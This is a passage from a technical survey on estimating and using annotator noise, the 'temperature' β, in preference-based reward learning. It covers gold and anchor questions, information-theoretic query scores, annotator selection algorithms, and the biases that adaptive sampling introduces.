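if a is not close to 1. Here α is the share of comparisons that each annotator answers, and a measures how informative the best annotators are. If three annotators have the same θ and the rest guess, a equals that θ. The factor α² appears because only comparisons that two annotators both answer reveal whether they agree. The factor a⁴ appears because agreement depends on the product of two values of θ, and the number of observations needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size. If the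 best annotators' accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, a halves and the company needs about 16 times as many comparisons. The algorithm that Bonald and Combes propose, which uses their three-annotator identity, matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

The identity gives practical numbers, but the constants in the proofs are too loose to do so. The table shows how many comparisons are needed to estimate one annotator's accuracy, relative to the number of gold questions needed for the same estimate. It assumes that three equally accurate annotators all answer the same comparisons, and that these are equally difficult.

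| Accuracy of all three | Comparisons needed, relative to gold |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 5 times |
| 60% | 19 times |

With accurate annotators, shared comparisons are nearly as good as gold questions for estimating β, and they also provide information about the reward. At the ideal difficulty, estimating β to within 20% takes about 75 shared comparisons, compared with 57 gold questions. With poor annotators, agreement is too close to chance to be useful.

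Another bound concerns the sign of θ, which is hard to determine if the crowd as a whole does barely better than chance. For a fixed number of annotators, halving their average θ quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which of them are usually right.

These methods can perform worse on real data than the theory suggests. Bonald and Combes tested their algorithm and several others on six public datasets. They first removed every worker with fewer than ten answers, because otherwise none of the methods consistently matched a simple majority vote. Even then, no method clearly beat the majority vote on four of the six datasets. Their own algorithm cut the error rate from 14% to 3% on a dataset of web search results, but raised it from 10% to 38% on a dataset of textual inferences.

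The table gives rough numbers for one annotator. The figures for β assume anchors of ideal difficulty unless otherwise noted in the design, and "within 20%" means a standard error of 20%.

| Aim | Design | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a random clicker | Gold that good annotators get right 90% of the time, stopping when the answer is clear | 6 to 8 on average |
| Catch a random clicker | Trivial gold, dismissing at the first mistake | 5 at most |
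| Tell 5% random answers from 20% | Trivial gold, stopping when the answer is clear | 40 to 60 on average |
| Notice when a worker becomes careless | Gold throughout the work | 1 question in 6 |
| Weight answers in a reward model | Anchors and a population prior | 6 to 12 per 100 answers |
| Rank two annotators whose β differs by a factor of 1.5 | Anchors | 80 each |
| Estimate β within 20% | Anchors | 57, or 48 with a prior |
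| Estimate β within 20% | Anchors with three gaps, when β could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 | 140 or more |
| Estimate β within 20% | Comparisons shared by three accurate annotators | 75 |
| Estimate β within 10% | Anchors | 228, or 219 with a prior |

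## How an uncertain temperature changes which comparison is asked next

The calculations so far mostly fix the number of calibration queries in advance. An active learner could instead score calibration queries alongside ordinary comparisons and ask one whenever it ranks highest. Whether the learner ever asks one depends on what kind of information the score measures.

### Three scores for one question

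When the reward weights w and the annotator's β are both uncertain, the learner can score a query with answer y in three ways.

The known-β score is the usual mutual information between the answer and the reward, with β treated as settled:

I(y; w | β) = H(y | β) − H(y | w, β).

The reward-only score also measures information about the reward, but allows for the uncertainty about β:

I(y; w) = H(y) − H(y | w).

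The joint score measures information about the reward and β together:

I(y; w, β) = H(y) − H(y | w, β).

Each entropy is an average over the possible values of whatever stands to the right of the bar. To find H(y | w), the learner first averages the annotator's chance of picking A over the possible values of β, then takes the entropy of the result. The chain rule of information theory connects the joint score to the reward-only score:

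I(y; w, β) = I(y; w) + I(y; β | w).

The last term is what the answer would reveal about β to someone who already knew the reward.

With β fixed at 1, as usual, Biyik and colleagues and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) both score only information about the reward. Uncertainty about noise remains, however. Biyik and colleagues allow the weight vector any length up to one, and a shorter vector predicts noisier answers, so its length affects noise as β would. Their score counts information about that length as information about the reward, so in practice it is a joint score for reward and noise.

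Statisticians call β a nuisance parameter if it is unknown but not of interest in itself. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives the general form of the reward-only score, for any split between parameters of interest and nuisance parameters. It warns that the best experiment for learning one quantity can differ drastically from the best experiment for learning everything unknown. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) chooses scientific experiments with a joint score, which adds the information about which family of models is right to the information about that family's parameters. A joint score makes sense when scientists want to know both, but in reward learning β is seldom of interest for its own sake.

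### A worked example

Suppose the two options in pair X differ by one unit in reward, but the learner has no idea which is better, so Δ is +1 or −1. The annotator's β is either 0.5 or 3, and all four combinations of Δ and β are equally likely. The annotator picks the better option 62% of the time if β is 0.5 and 95% of the time if β is 3, for an average of 79%.

Before the annotator answers, A and B are equally likely choices, so H(y) is 1 bit. The annotator's noise accounts for 0.956 bits of this if β is 0.5 and 0.275 if β is 3, or 0.616 on average. If β is known, the answer gives 1 − 0.616 = 0.384 bits about the reward. If β is unknown, the learner must model the annotator as right 79% of the time. That noise has an entropy of 0.746 bits, so the answer gives only 0.254 bits about the reward.

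The answer to an anchor comparison with a known gap of +1 gives no information about the reward. Its entropy is 0.746 bits, of which 0.616 is noise and the remaining 0.130 is information about β.

The last pair, Z, has options six units apart, and the learner is already 93% sure which is better. The table gives all three scores in bits.

| Query | Known β | Reward only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
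| X: one unit apart, order unknown | 0.384 | 0.254 | 0.384 |
| Z: six units apart, order 93% certain | 0.296 | 0.276 | 0.300 |
| Anchor: gap of +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.130 |

The known-β score favours X, but the reward-only score favours Z. An annotator with β = 0.5 gets Z right 95% of the time and one with β = 3 almost always does, so the learner can interpret the answer without an accurate estimate of β. An answer about X could be nearly conclusive or close to random, depending on β. Uncertainty about β therefore shifts the reward-only score towards easier questions, even if the learner can already predict the answers fairly well.

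The joint score ranks X first again because it includes another 0.130 bits for information about β. The learner can't use that information yet. A careful annotator and a careless one are equally likely to pick A, so after one answer the learner still gives each value of β a 50% chance. It has learned only that β is probably 3 (60%) if the annotator's choice was right, and probably 0.5 (89%) if it was wrong. To learn anything about β alone, it has to learn more about which option is better.

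As long as β is positive, the joint score also never ranks an anchor above an ordinary pair whose gap is the same size but whose order is uncertain. The annotator's noise is the same for both, and the answer to the ordinary pair is at least as hard to predict. The joint score will therefore select an anchor only if the anchor's gap is a better size than the gaps of the available ordinary pairs.

### Why a one-step learner doesn't calibrate

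The answer to a pure calibration query, such as an anchor, depends only on β. If the learner's beliefs about β and the reward are independent, as they usually are at the start, the answer gives no information about the reward, and the query's reward-only score is exactly zero. Any ordinary comparison that is informative about the reward scores higher, so a learner that looks one step ahead and uses only this score will never ask a pure calibration query while its beliefs are independent.

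Once the annotator has picked A in pair X, the learner's belief that A is better is no longer independent of its belief that the annotator is consistent. An anchor would now provide 0.018 bits about X, because it would show how far to trust the first answer. But asking about X again would provide 0.127 bits, so the learner still doesn't choose the anchor.

Looking two steps ahead doesn't help either if those are the last two questions and X is the only pair that matters.

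| Two questions | Bits about the reward | Bits about β |
|---|---|---|
| X twice | 0.381 | 0.138 |
| Anchor, then X | 0.271 | 0.130 |

Asking about X twice is better on both counts. An annotator with β = 3 repeats their choice 91% of the time and one with β = 0.5 only 53% of the time, so the second answer helps the learner estimate both β and the reward. This assumes that the annotator doesn't remember the first answer.

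### When an anchor repays its cost

Suppose now that the learner has many unrelated pairs like X and can ask about each only once. It never sees a repeat, so ordinary answers don't show whether the annotator is consistent. Each answer gives 0.254 bits without calibration and 0.271 bits after one anchor. The anchor therefore adds just under 0.018 bits to each later question but replaces a question that would have given 0.254 bits, so it takes about 15 later questions to make up for the one it replaced.

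If the learner can ask 100 questions, it should use several anchors. The table shows the total information the learner gets about the reward when it asks the anchors first and then one question about each remaining pair.

| Anchors | Bits per later question | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.254 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 0.323 | 30.7 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 0.375 | 30.0 |

Using about ten anchors is best and raises the total by a quarter. The earlier calculation for weighting annotators' answers gave a similar number, about 13 per 100.

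These totals add up the information about each pair separately. If the learner instead measures its information about all the pairs jointly, the anchors never make up for the ordinary questions they replace. This is because β has just two equally likely values, so there is only one bit of uncertainty about it. Separate totals count that uncertainty against the learner on every pair, whereas a joint count does so only once. On a joint count, 100 ordinary questions yield at least 37.4 bits, and ten anchors followed by 90 ordinary questions yield at most 34.6. A single anchor recovers at most 0.130 bits, however many questions follow it.

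The right way to count depends on what the learner will do with the answers. If it will go with the annotator's choice on every pair, it doesn't need β, because β won't change which options it picks. If it has to state how likely each choice is to be right, or decide whether a choice is safe to act on without a second opinion, it needs β for every pair, so the separate count is appropriate.

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) choose the question that should bring the plausible reward functions closest to agreement, on a measure that the designer picks. They argue that information about the weights is often wasted, since many different weights lead to the same behaviour. If the method were also applied to β, knowing β would have no direct benefit when the measure is how the rewards rank trajectories. It would matter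 when the measure is how well they predict people's answers, because β sets the probability of each answer. In three test settings, the method did up to 85% better than mutual information at learning rewards that carried over to new domains.

### Looking further ahead

The benefit of calibration comes through later questions, so a learner could account for it by planning ahead, but exact planning is intractable. With 100 candidate queries and two possible answers to each, looking five questions ahead means considering 200⁵, or 320 billion, sequences of queries and answers.

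*Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) does the planning before the experiment by training a policy, a rule that maps the questions and answers so far to the next question. The training rewards sequences that make the true values of the target parameters easy to tell apart from alternatives, after averaging over the nuisance parameters. During the experiment, the computer only has to apply the rule. With β as a nuisance parameter, such a policy could learn to start with a few anchors if they helped later, even though no one-step score would select them.

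*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* also treats the whole series of questions as one decision problem, choosing a pair and a worker at each step. A simpler alternative is to reserve a share of the questions for calibration, such as the ten anchors in the example. This requires a rough estimate of how many questions the annotator will answer, but the learner doesn't have to plan them.

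### Paying extra for information about the annotator

A learner can also keep its one-step score and inflate the value of learning about the annotator. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, do this in Crowd-BT, the model that gives each annotator a fixed probability of reversing their answer. The active version keeps a bell curve for each option's reward and a separate distribution for each annotator's reliability. For every possible question it calculates how far the answer should shift these distributions, and ranks the questions by

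(shift in the two rewards) + γ × (shift in the annotator's reliability).

With γ = 0, the learner counts only information about the reward. Chen and colleagues describe γ = 1 as the traditional information gain, but recommend 5 when the budget is small and 10 when it is large. Crowd-BT doesn't need anyone to supply anchors, because once many answers have settled the order of a pair, that pair can serve as a test for other annotators.

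In the worked example, a score of this form is 0.254 bits for X and 0.130γ for the anchor. X's score includes nothing for information about β because the learner keeps its beliefs about the reward and the annotator separate, and an answer about X doesn't by itself shift the belief about β. The anchor therefore scores higher than X once γ exceeds about 1.95, which would never happen under the true joint score.

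The weight γ is a crude substitute for planning. If an anchor adds just under 0.018 bits to each of n later questions, the total equals 0.130γ bits now when γ is about 0.135n. By that estimate, γ should be 5 when an annotator has 37 questions left and 10 when 74 are left. The weight should therefore fall as the questions run out, and Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a large γ and halving it after every quarter of the budget.

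They tested different values of the weight γ on 100 simulated annotators who agreed with the true order 67% of the time on average. With γ = 0, accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell, because the learner gave many pairs to bad annotators without identifying them. With γ = 30, accuracy rose slowly because the learner used most of its first few hundred questions to test annotators. Setting γ to 5 avoided both problems.

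The benefit depended on how reliable the annotators were. In another set of simulations, Chen and colleagues first estimated each annotator's reliability from five gold pairs, then averaged accuracy over the whole run. For annotators who were right 67% of the time, raising γ from 0 to 5 increased average accuracy from 0.75 to 0.81. For annotators who were right 91% of the time, the same increase in γ made almost no difference.

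When annotators were right only a third of the time and the learner started out trusting everyone, average accuracy was at most 0.25 for every weight γ tested, so the learner had the ranking largely backwards. Starting from the five gold pairs raised accuracy to about 0.8. Shejole and colleagues criticise Crowd-BT for requiring gold answers to get started, but Chen and colleagues recommend them only for crowds with many spammers and malicious annotators, and otherwise start by assuming that every annotator is perfect.

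They also tested the method on the 12,728 reading-difficulty judgments in Passage. The table shows how many comparisons the learner needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy any method achieved with all the data.

| Share of best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

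Most of the saving comes from choosing questions actively. Giving extra weight to information about annotators slowed the learner slightly at first and helped only near the end, where a γ of 5 cut the number of comparisons by about a quarter. Passage is a fairly easy test of calibration, since its annotators were fairly reliable overall and none could give more than 40 judgments. The same weight should help more in a less reliable crowd where each annotator answers hundreds of questions.

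### The same choice in psychophysics

Vision researchers face the same choice between scores when they measure an observer's threshold and are unsure of the slope, the counterpart of β. The original psi method uses the joint score for threshold and slope. Prins's psi-marginal method modifies it so that the experimenter can average out any parameter not of interest. Prins's compromise on the lapse rate, described earlier, is one use of this method.

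The Palamedes Toolbox lets an experimenter choose among the three scores through a setting for each parameter. Treating the slope as a parameter of primary interest gives the joint score, treating it as a nuisance parameter gives the counterpart of the reward-only score, and fixing it at an assumed value gives the counterpart of the known-β score.

In one of Prins's simulations, treating the slope as well as the lapse rate as a nuisance parameter changed which stimuli the method chose. Its estimate of the threshold became more precise, and its estimate of the slope became less precise. Similarly, a reward learner that averages out β should learn the reward faster but produce a poorer estimate of β for use elsewhere.

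Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, measured how much this can matter by simulating observers taking a vision test of 60 to 120 trials. With 120 trials, the psi-marginal method estimated thresholds 1.6 times as precisely as the original psi method. With 60 trials, it was about as precise as the original method with 120.

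Averaging out the slope did not make the method worse at detecting people who answered at random. In the harder version of the test, where the software allowed for performance that falls again at high intensities, the original method reported measurable vision for more than a fifth of random responders. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120.

These gains may not carry over fully to reward learning. A vision test measures one threshold, and most stimuli near it carry information about both threshold and slope, so the method calibrates the observer during the test. A reward has many weights, and an annotator who answers one question about each of many unrelated pairs reveals little about β. Psi-marginal also looks only one step ahead. If its prior treats the lapse rate and the threshold as independent, it assigns no value on the first trial to a stimulus that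 reveals only the lapse rate, like the anchor in the example. It will choose such a stimulus only after other answers have made its estimates of the two dependent on each other.

### The right β for choosing and the right β for learning

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a learner that could ask for comparisons, demonstrations or emergency stops, each with its own β. They wanted to measure separately how much a wrong β harms the choice of question and the interpretation of the answer. They therefore tested four versions of the learner, which used either the correct β values or a single default value at each of these two stages.

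| True β: comparisons, demonstrations, stops | Default β | Stage where the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.1, 1 | 1 | Choosing the query |
| 0.5, 1, 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting the answer |

In the first case, the learner using the default β could not tell that comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations, so it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. The default was also too low for comparisons, but this did little harm to how the learner interpreted them. In the second case, the learner using the default mostly asked for demonstrations, which was the right choice, but it trusted them as if their β were ten times its true value. In a further case, comparisons were the most reliable kind of feedback and the default was too high for all three kinds. Using the correct β to choose the kind of feedback was again very important, and using it to interpret the feedback mattered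 more than in the first case.

The best kind of question depends on β, even when β is the same for every kind. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, but comparisons gave more when it was low. They explain this with a small artificial example. Someone giving a demonstration can do anything, and a careless person will often do something that reveals little about what they want. A comparison limits the person to two options the learner picked because the choice between them is revealing. But the learner may pick two options that differ in a way the person doesn't care about, so a consistent person reveals more by demonstrating.

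In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot uses β to direct its questions towards the features whose reward weights it wants to learn. In every query, it gives each feature of a trajectory a separate β, which represents how much that feature influences the person's answer. If a feature's β is zero, the answer reveals nothing about that feature's weight, so the mutual information score favours pairs that differ in other ways. The β values are inputs, so if they are wrong, the robot will ask about the wrong features.

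Ghosal and colleagues also tested active selection in their study of seven people, using the β values from the calibration phase. The learner chose among answers the people had already given. The table gives the p-values for the difference between the fitted β and a default of 1.

| Feedback | p-value |
|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.34 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.02 |
| Active choice between the two | 0.0001 |

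The fitted β helped most when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. The p-value of 0.0001 probably overstates the evidence, since the analysis covered 35 trials, five from each person, and trials from the same person are not independent. The design also favoured a large effect because it made demonstrations harder to give than comparisons. People had to give demonstrations at six steps a second with slipping controls, while they had unlimited time for comparisons and could see how long each path spent on each colour. A learner that knew the two values of β could avoid the demonstrations.

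Choosing between an easy kind of feedback and a hard one is simpler than choosing between two comparisons, where the choice depends on both β and the size of each gap. The learner in this study also treated the fitted β as exact, so it used the known-β score with a better value of β and did not consider whether to use a question to learn more about β.

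## How estimated temperatures change which annotator is asked

An active learner with several annotators can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The most informative annotator is not always the one with the highest β.

Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is one unit or three. Over 100 comparisons of A and B, an annotator with β = 1 will make about 27 mistakes if the gap is one unit and about five if it is three, so the number of mistakes reveals the gap. An annotator with β = 6 will probably make no mistakes in either case, which confirms the order but gives almost no information about the size of the gap.

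One answer gives β²p(1 − p) of information about the gap Δ. For a fixed gap, this is highest when βΔ is about 2.4, so the best annotator to ask has β ≈ 2.4/Δ.

| Annotator's β | Exact tie | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.049 |
| 2.4 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.09 | almost 0 |

When two options are tied, the most consistent annotator is by far the best one to ask, but noisier annotators become the better choice as the gap widens. A learner that can choose its questions needs noisier annotators less, because it can give the annotator with β = 6 a closer pair, such as two robot trajectories that differ in the same way but by less. Noisy annotators are most useful when the learner cannot choose the pair, or when every available gap is wide.

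### A score for choosing the annotator

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It draws a pair of options at random and works out, for each annotator, how accurate its belief about the reward weights w should be after that annotator's answer. It then asks the annotator with the lowest expected error:

β* = argmin_β E[ error of the updated belief ].

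The average runs over the weights the learner considers possible and the annotator's possible answers. Barnett and colleagues measure error either by squared distance from the true weights or by log loss, which is −ln of the probability of the true weights under the learner's belief. Choosing the annotator who minimises expected log loss is the same as choosing the one who maximises the known-β score.

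They worked out which β is best when the belief about a single weight is a bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero, the learner does not know which option is better, and the highest β is best. A high β is also best if the curve is very wide. A lower β is best when the curve is narrow and centred away from zero, because the learner is then nearly certain which option is better and is unsure only of the weight's size.

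In their simulation, a system learned how much diners care about a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It had 21 annotators, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions. Choosing annotators by either error measure beat picking at random, always asking the most consistent annotator, and always asking the one with β = 1. The best annotator's β fell as the system's belief about the diners' preferences narrowed.

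Comparatively irrational annotators are often more informative, which Barnett and colleagues call surprising. It is less surprising given the scale of the rewards. Weights ran from −10 to 10 and two of the three features from 1 to 10, so the rewards of two restaurants typically differed by about 30. With a difference that large, even an annotator with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, errs only about once in 400 questions.

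The algorithm also assumes that every β is known, which Barnett and colleagues list as a limitation. This assumption matters a great deal here because the mistakes give information about, among other things, the overall size of the weights, and the answers determine that size only if β is known.

### Planning when and whom to ask

Barnett's algorithm looks one question ahead, and its only task is to learn. In the hidden utility bandit that Freedman and colleagues introduced, the agent also has a reason to stop asking, because at each step it must choose between asking an annotator and acting. Acting earns a reward that the agent cannot see. Asking carries a penalty but shows which actions are worth taking.

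In the conference example, the system each day either recommends a conference to the student or asks one of three professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50, to compare two types of paper. The only drawback of asking is that the student gets no recommendation that day. The system keeps a belief about the value of each type of paper and the mix of types at each conference. It simulates many possible sequences of recommendations, questions and answers, then takes the first step of the most promising plan. It therefore asks only when better recommendations later should make up for the one it skips.

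Freedman and colleagues ran this planner, Active Teacher Selection, on 20 versions of the problem for 1,000 steps each. They compared it with systems that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. The planner earned the most reward, with early rewards counted more heavily, and estimated the papers' values most accurately. By the end, the systems that explored for 100 or 200 steps recommended the best conference about as often as the planner did. A version of the planner that chose when to ask but was assigned a professor at random typically failed to identify the best conference.

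Choosing whom to ask was easy in this test because two of the professors are nearly useless. The one with β = 0.01 picks the better of two types of paper seven points apart 51.7% of the time, and the systems with fixed exploration had to learn from this professor. Freedman and colleagues argue that the noisy professor can be more informative than the one with β = 50, whose answers never reveal the size of the gap between two types. This follows from the formula, but estimating a gap to within one point from the noisy professor's answers would take about 40,000 questions. With an annotator whose β is 0.8, estimating a three-point gap that precisely would take about 20. The planner's advantage probably came from asking the professor with β = 50 which types were better.

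In the vaccine case study, the annotators are COVID-19 tests with different prices. The planner found the best vaccine with few tests. A rule that assigned vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward because it avoided the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine was best. The value of testing therefore depends on how that knowledge is used after the trial.

Freedman and colleagues estimate each β beforehand from repeats of one pair and give the planner these estimates as fixed values. They note that the planner could instead treat β as another hidden quantity, but this would make the problem harder to solve. With ten possible values for each of three annotators, the number of possible states would grow a thousandfold. Because the planner treats β as fixed, it assigns no value to a question that would only improve the estimate of β.

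### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

Both methods choose comparisons at random. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the more general problem as scoring every combination of comparison and annotator and selecting the one with the highest score. Their *Dual Active Learning* algorithm uses D-optimality for the score and lets each annotator's β differ by subject.

1. It fits the reward weights to the answers so far and computes the information matrix H, which records how much those answers reveal about each direction of the weights.
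2. It gives each combination the score β²p(1 − p) × ψᵀH⁻¹ψ, where ψ is the difference between the options' features and β is the annotator's value for that subject.
3. It asks the highest-scoring question, refits the weights and starts again.

The first factor is the quantity in the table above, and the second, ψᵀH⁻¹ψ, is the learner's uncertainty about the gap between these two options. Liu and colleagues use this score to prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. They note that β² rises with β while p(1 − p) can fall. That alone does not show that the product β²p(1 − p) ever falls, but it does fall once βΔ passes 2.4.

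They conclude that developers should not rely only on lawyers to compare answers about law. The score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a lawyer with β = 2.4 is nine times as informative on a near-tie as an economist with β = 0.8, and an algorithm that chooses the comparison as well as the annotator can select near-ties.

Their main simulation had 20 annotators, five subjects and 10,000 candidate comparisons, from which each method chose 1,000.

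| What the learner chooses | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator | 1.25 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 |
| Neither | 3.30 |

Choosing comparisons helped more than choosing annotators, and doing both helped most. All these errors are large, however. The true weight vector has length 1.12, so setting every weight to zero would have given a smaller error than any of these methods. The dual method still led to the best decisions, which depend less on the vector's length.

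To test on real preferences, Liu and colleagues took 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They estimated β for each group and topic jointly with the reward, setting β to 1 for every group in the first topic. Setting it for one group would have been enough to fix the unit. Doing so for the other 13 as well amounts to assuming that all groups are equally consistent in that topic, although their β can still differ in the remaining 21. Even if the fit used all the data, each combination of group and topic would have about 137 comparisons on average. The standard error in β would then be 13% if the reward were known and the questions were ideal, so the real errors must be larger.

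Liu and colleagues then treated these estimates as exact and used each method to choose 5,000 comparisons. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with known preferences, the dual method's reward model picked the preferred answer 90.6% of the time, versus 79.0% for random selection. Gains were smaller on programming questions, and other methods sometimes did slightly better on Java and Go.

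They also used each reward model to pick the best of two to four answers that people had already scored. When the algorithm chose questions in batches of 50, the dual method's picks averaged 69.7, against 68.7 for random selection. With batches of 100, the dual method led by half a point, and choosing only the comparison or only the annotator did worse than choosing both at random. The budget of 5,000 also excludes the answers used to estimate β, which a company starting without any data would have to buy.

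In an earlier set of experiments with three language models as annotators, Liu and colleagues required each annotator's β values to add up to 10 across five subjects. This gave every annotator the same average consistency, so the algorithm could learn which annotator was better at each subject but not which was better overall.

### When the estimates are wrong

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when β is wrong. They drew true values between 0 and 2, then added a random error of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each value that the algorithm used to select questions. The resulting decisions stayed about as good. However, the test covered only question selection, and all the errors were upward. If an annotator's β is underestimated instead, the learner may stop asking them.

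Suppose two annotators answer equally hard questions correctly 90% and 80% of the time. The learner asks each of them five gold questions, then always asks whoever has the better record, which it keeps updating. The better annotator has an 8% chance of getting at least two of the five wrong, and so scoring 60% or less. Unless the other annotator also starts badly, the learner then asks them instead, and their record settles near 80%. That record will probably never fall to 60%, so the learner will probably never return to the better annotator and correct the low score.

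A lucky annotator gets more questions, which bring their record back towards the truth, but an unlucky one gets fewer, so their record tends to stay too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this asymmetry biases averages downwards under a broad class of rules that favour options with good records. Suppose the learner asks each of the two annotators here one question, then gives a third question to whoever did better, or to the first annotator if they tie. The paper's formula shows that the better annotator's measured accuracy will be 3.6 percentage points too low on average.

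*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that asking an annotator fewer questions after a bad start is enough to bias the learner's estimate of that annotator, even if the learner never drops them. The bias grows with the noise in the answers.

An annotator who makes no mistakes in a short test can also be locked out, because their estimated β is then very high or infinite. Under that estimate, their answers to all but the closest pairs are predictable, so those questions get a low D-optimal score and the learner gives them to someone else.

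Joint estimation creates another feedback loop. If the learner mostly asks one annotator, the fitted reward mostly reflects that annotator's answers, including any systematic mistakes. Other annotators then appear to make mistakes whenever they disagree with that reward, so their estimated β falls and the learner asks them even less.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that learners that always choose the option that looks best so far commonly get stuck on a worse one, and succeed only on problems that are easy for any reasonable method. When the best choice depends on the situation, as the best annotator depends on the subject, both success and failure are common.

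Active selection may also lose its advantage when the labels come from real crowds. In a test on crowd-sourced labels, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found that none of its active methods beat random selection. Those methods assumed a single annotator, so the test doesn't show whether modelling the differences between annotators would have helped.

### Keeping annotators in the running

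*Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that drops an annotator only when the upper confidence limit on their accuracy falls below another annotator's lower limit. The algorithm ranks items by inserting them one at a time into a sorted list. It sends each comparison to a random annotator from the current pool and repeats it until the answer is clear. Once an item has its place, the algorithm uses the settled order to score everyone's earlier answers, so it needs no gold questions.

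In simulations with nine annotators, at most three of whom were more accurate than the rest, choosing annotators by their estimated temperatures took nearly as few comparisons as asking only the best annotator from the start. A simpler method first tested every annotator on one pair and then relied on the winner. Those tests were wasted when no annotator stood out.

The waiting period grows with the square of the number of annotators. To rank 100 items with 95% confidence, the algorithm collects about 1,600 comparisons before it can drop any of nine annotators, and about 240,000 before it can drop any of 100 annotators. Wu and colleagues also assume that each annotator is equally accurate on every pair, so the most accurate one is always the best to ask. They leave the logistic model to future work.

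A less drastic remedy is optimism, which means ranking annotators by the upper end of the plausible range instead of by the best estimate. An annotator with three right answers out of five could plausibly be 92% accurate, while one with 80 out of 100 could plausibly be at most about 86% accurate, so the learner asks the first one again. In the logistic model, the learner should use the upper end of the range for the score, not for β, because a higher β sometimes makes an answer less informative. When it interprets the answer, it should use its ordinary estimate of β, since overestimating β there does more harm than underestimating it.

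In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the learner draws a random value for each annotator from its current belief before each question and acts as if those values were true. If it started with no opinion about anyone's accuracy, it would send about one question in ten to the annotator with three out of five correct, which is frequent enough to discover a mistake without losing much in the meantime.

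Neither remedy removes the bias that Nie and colleagues describe, though in their simulations a method based on confidence limits was less biased than one that always chose the option with the best record. Reserving a fixed share of queries for calibration does remove it, as long as the schedule doesn't depend on earlier answers and the learner estimates β from those queries alone. If a company reserves 5% of 5,000 questions for this and rotates them among ten annotators, each gets 25, which at ideal difficulty is enough to estimate β with a standard error of about 30%. That is too imprecise to rank similar annotators, but it should identify a good annotator whom the learner has wrongly rated as poor.

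### Groups that the learner rarely asks

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. If the estimates are biased, the learner will ask some groups too rarely and miss their views. Prices can have a similar effect if the most expensive experts come from privileged groups. The risk is more direct in a method like *Dual Active Learning*, which estimates one β for a whole group in each topic on PRISM, so a low estimate can exclude everyone in the group.

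A group of annotators can get a low β estimate without being careless. Suppose all annotators follow their own preferences 90% of the time, but a minority wants the opposite of the majority on 30% of questions. If the fitted reward follows the majority, a minority annotator will agree with it only 66% of the time. On equally hard pairs, their estimated β will be about 70% below its true value. For close pairs the D-optimal score is proportional to β², so their answers will score about an eleventh of what they should, and the learner will nearly always select someone from the majority instead.

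Freedman and colleagues suggest limiting how unevenly the learner distributes its questions and auditing the estimates for demographic bias. A minimum quota guarantees that the minority gets questions, but the fit will still give their answers little weight while their estimated β is too low. Repeated queries can help with the audit because the minority annotators in this example would repeat their choices as often as the majority.

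## When one temperature does not describe an annotator

Calibration queries measure β on one set of questions. A learner that uses this β to weight answers to other questions assumes that it is the same there. The learner can test this by repeating some ordinary comparisons. Suppose an annotator's answers to anchor comparisons give a β of 2.4, and the options in each repeated pair are one unit apart, as estimated from other annotators' answers. If β is the same on these pairs, the annotator should repeat their choice on about 85% of them. A repeat rate of only 60% implies a β of about 0.96, which is 60% lower than on the anchors.

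A learner that kept the calibration value would trust the ordinary answers too much, which did more harm than trusting them too little in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. Calibration queries tend to cause this error because someone has to be sure of their answers in advance. Attention checks are an extreme case. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that questions such as "What is the third word on this page?" look so unlike the real task that an annotator can pass them and still do the task badly.

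### Gaps that are hard to see

A comparison can be hard because the options are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that people rarely notice, such as a fluent report with an error on its third page. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases by giving every comparison its own β. The log-odds of picking A are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward gap that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much of it gets through, and η is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people look closely only when it is worth the effort.

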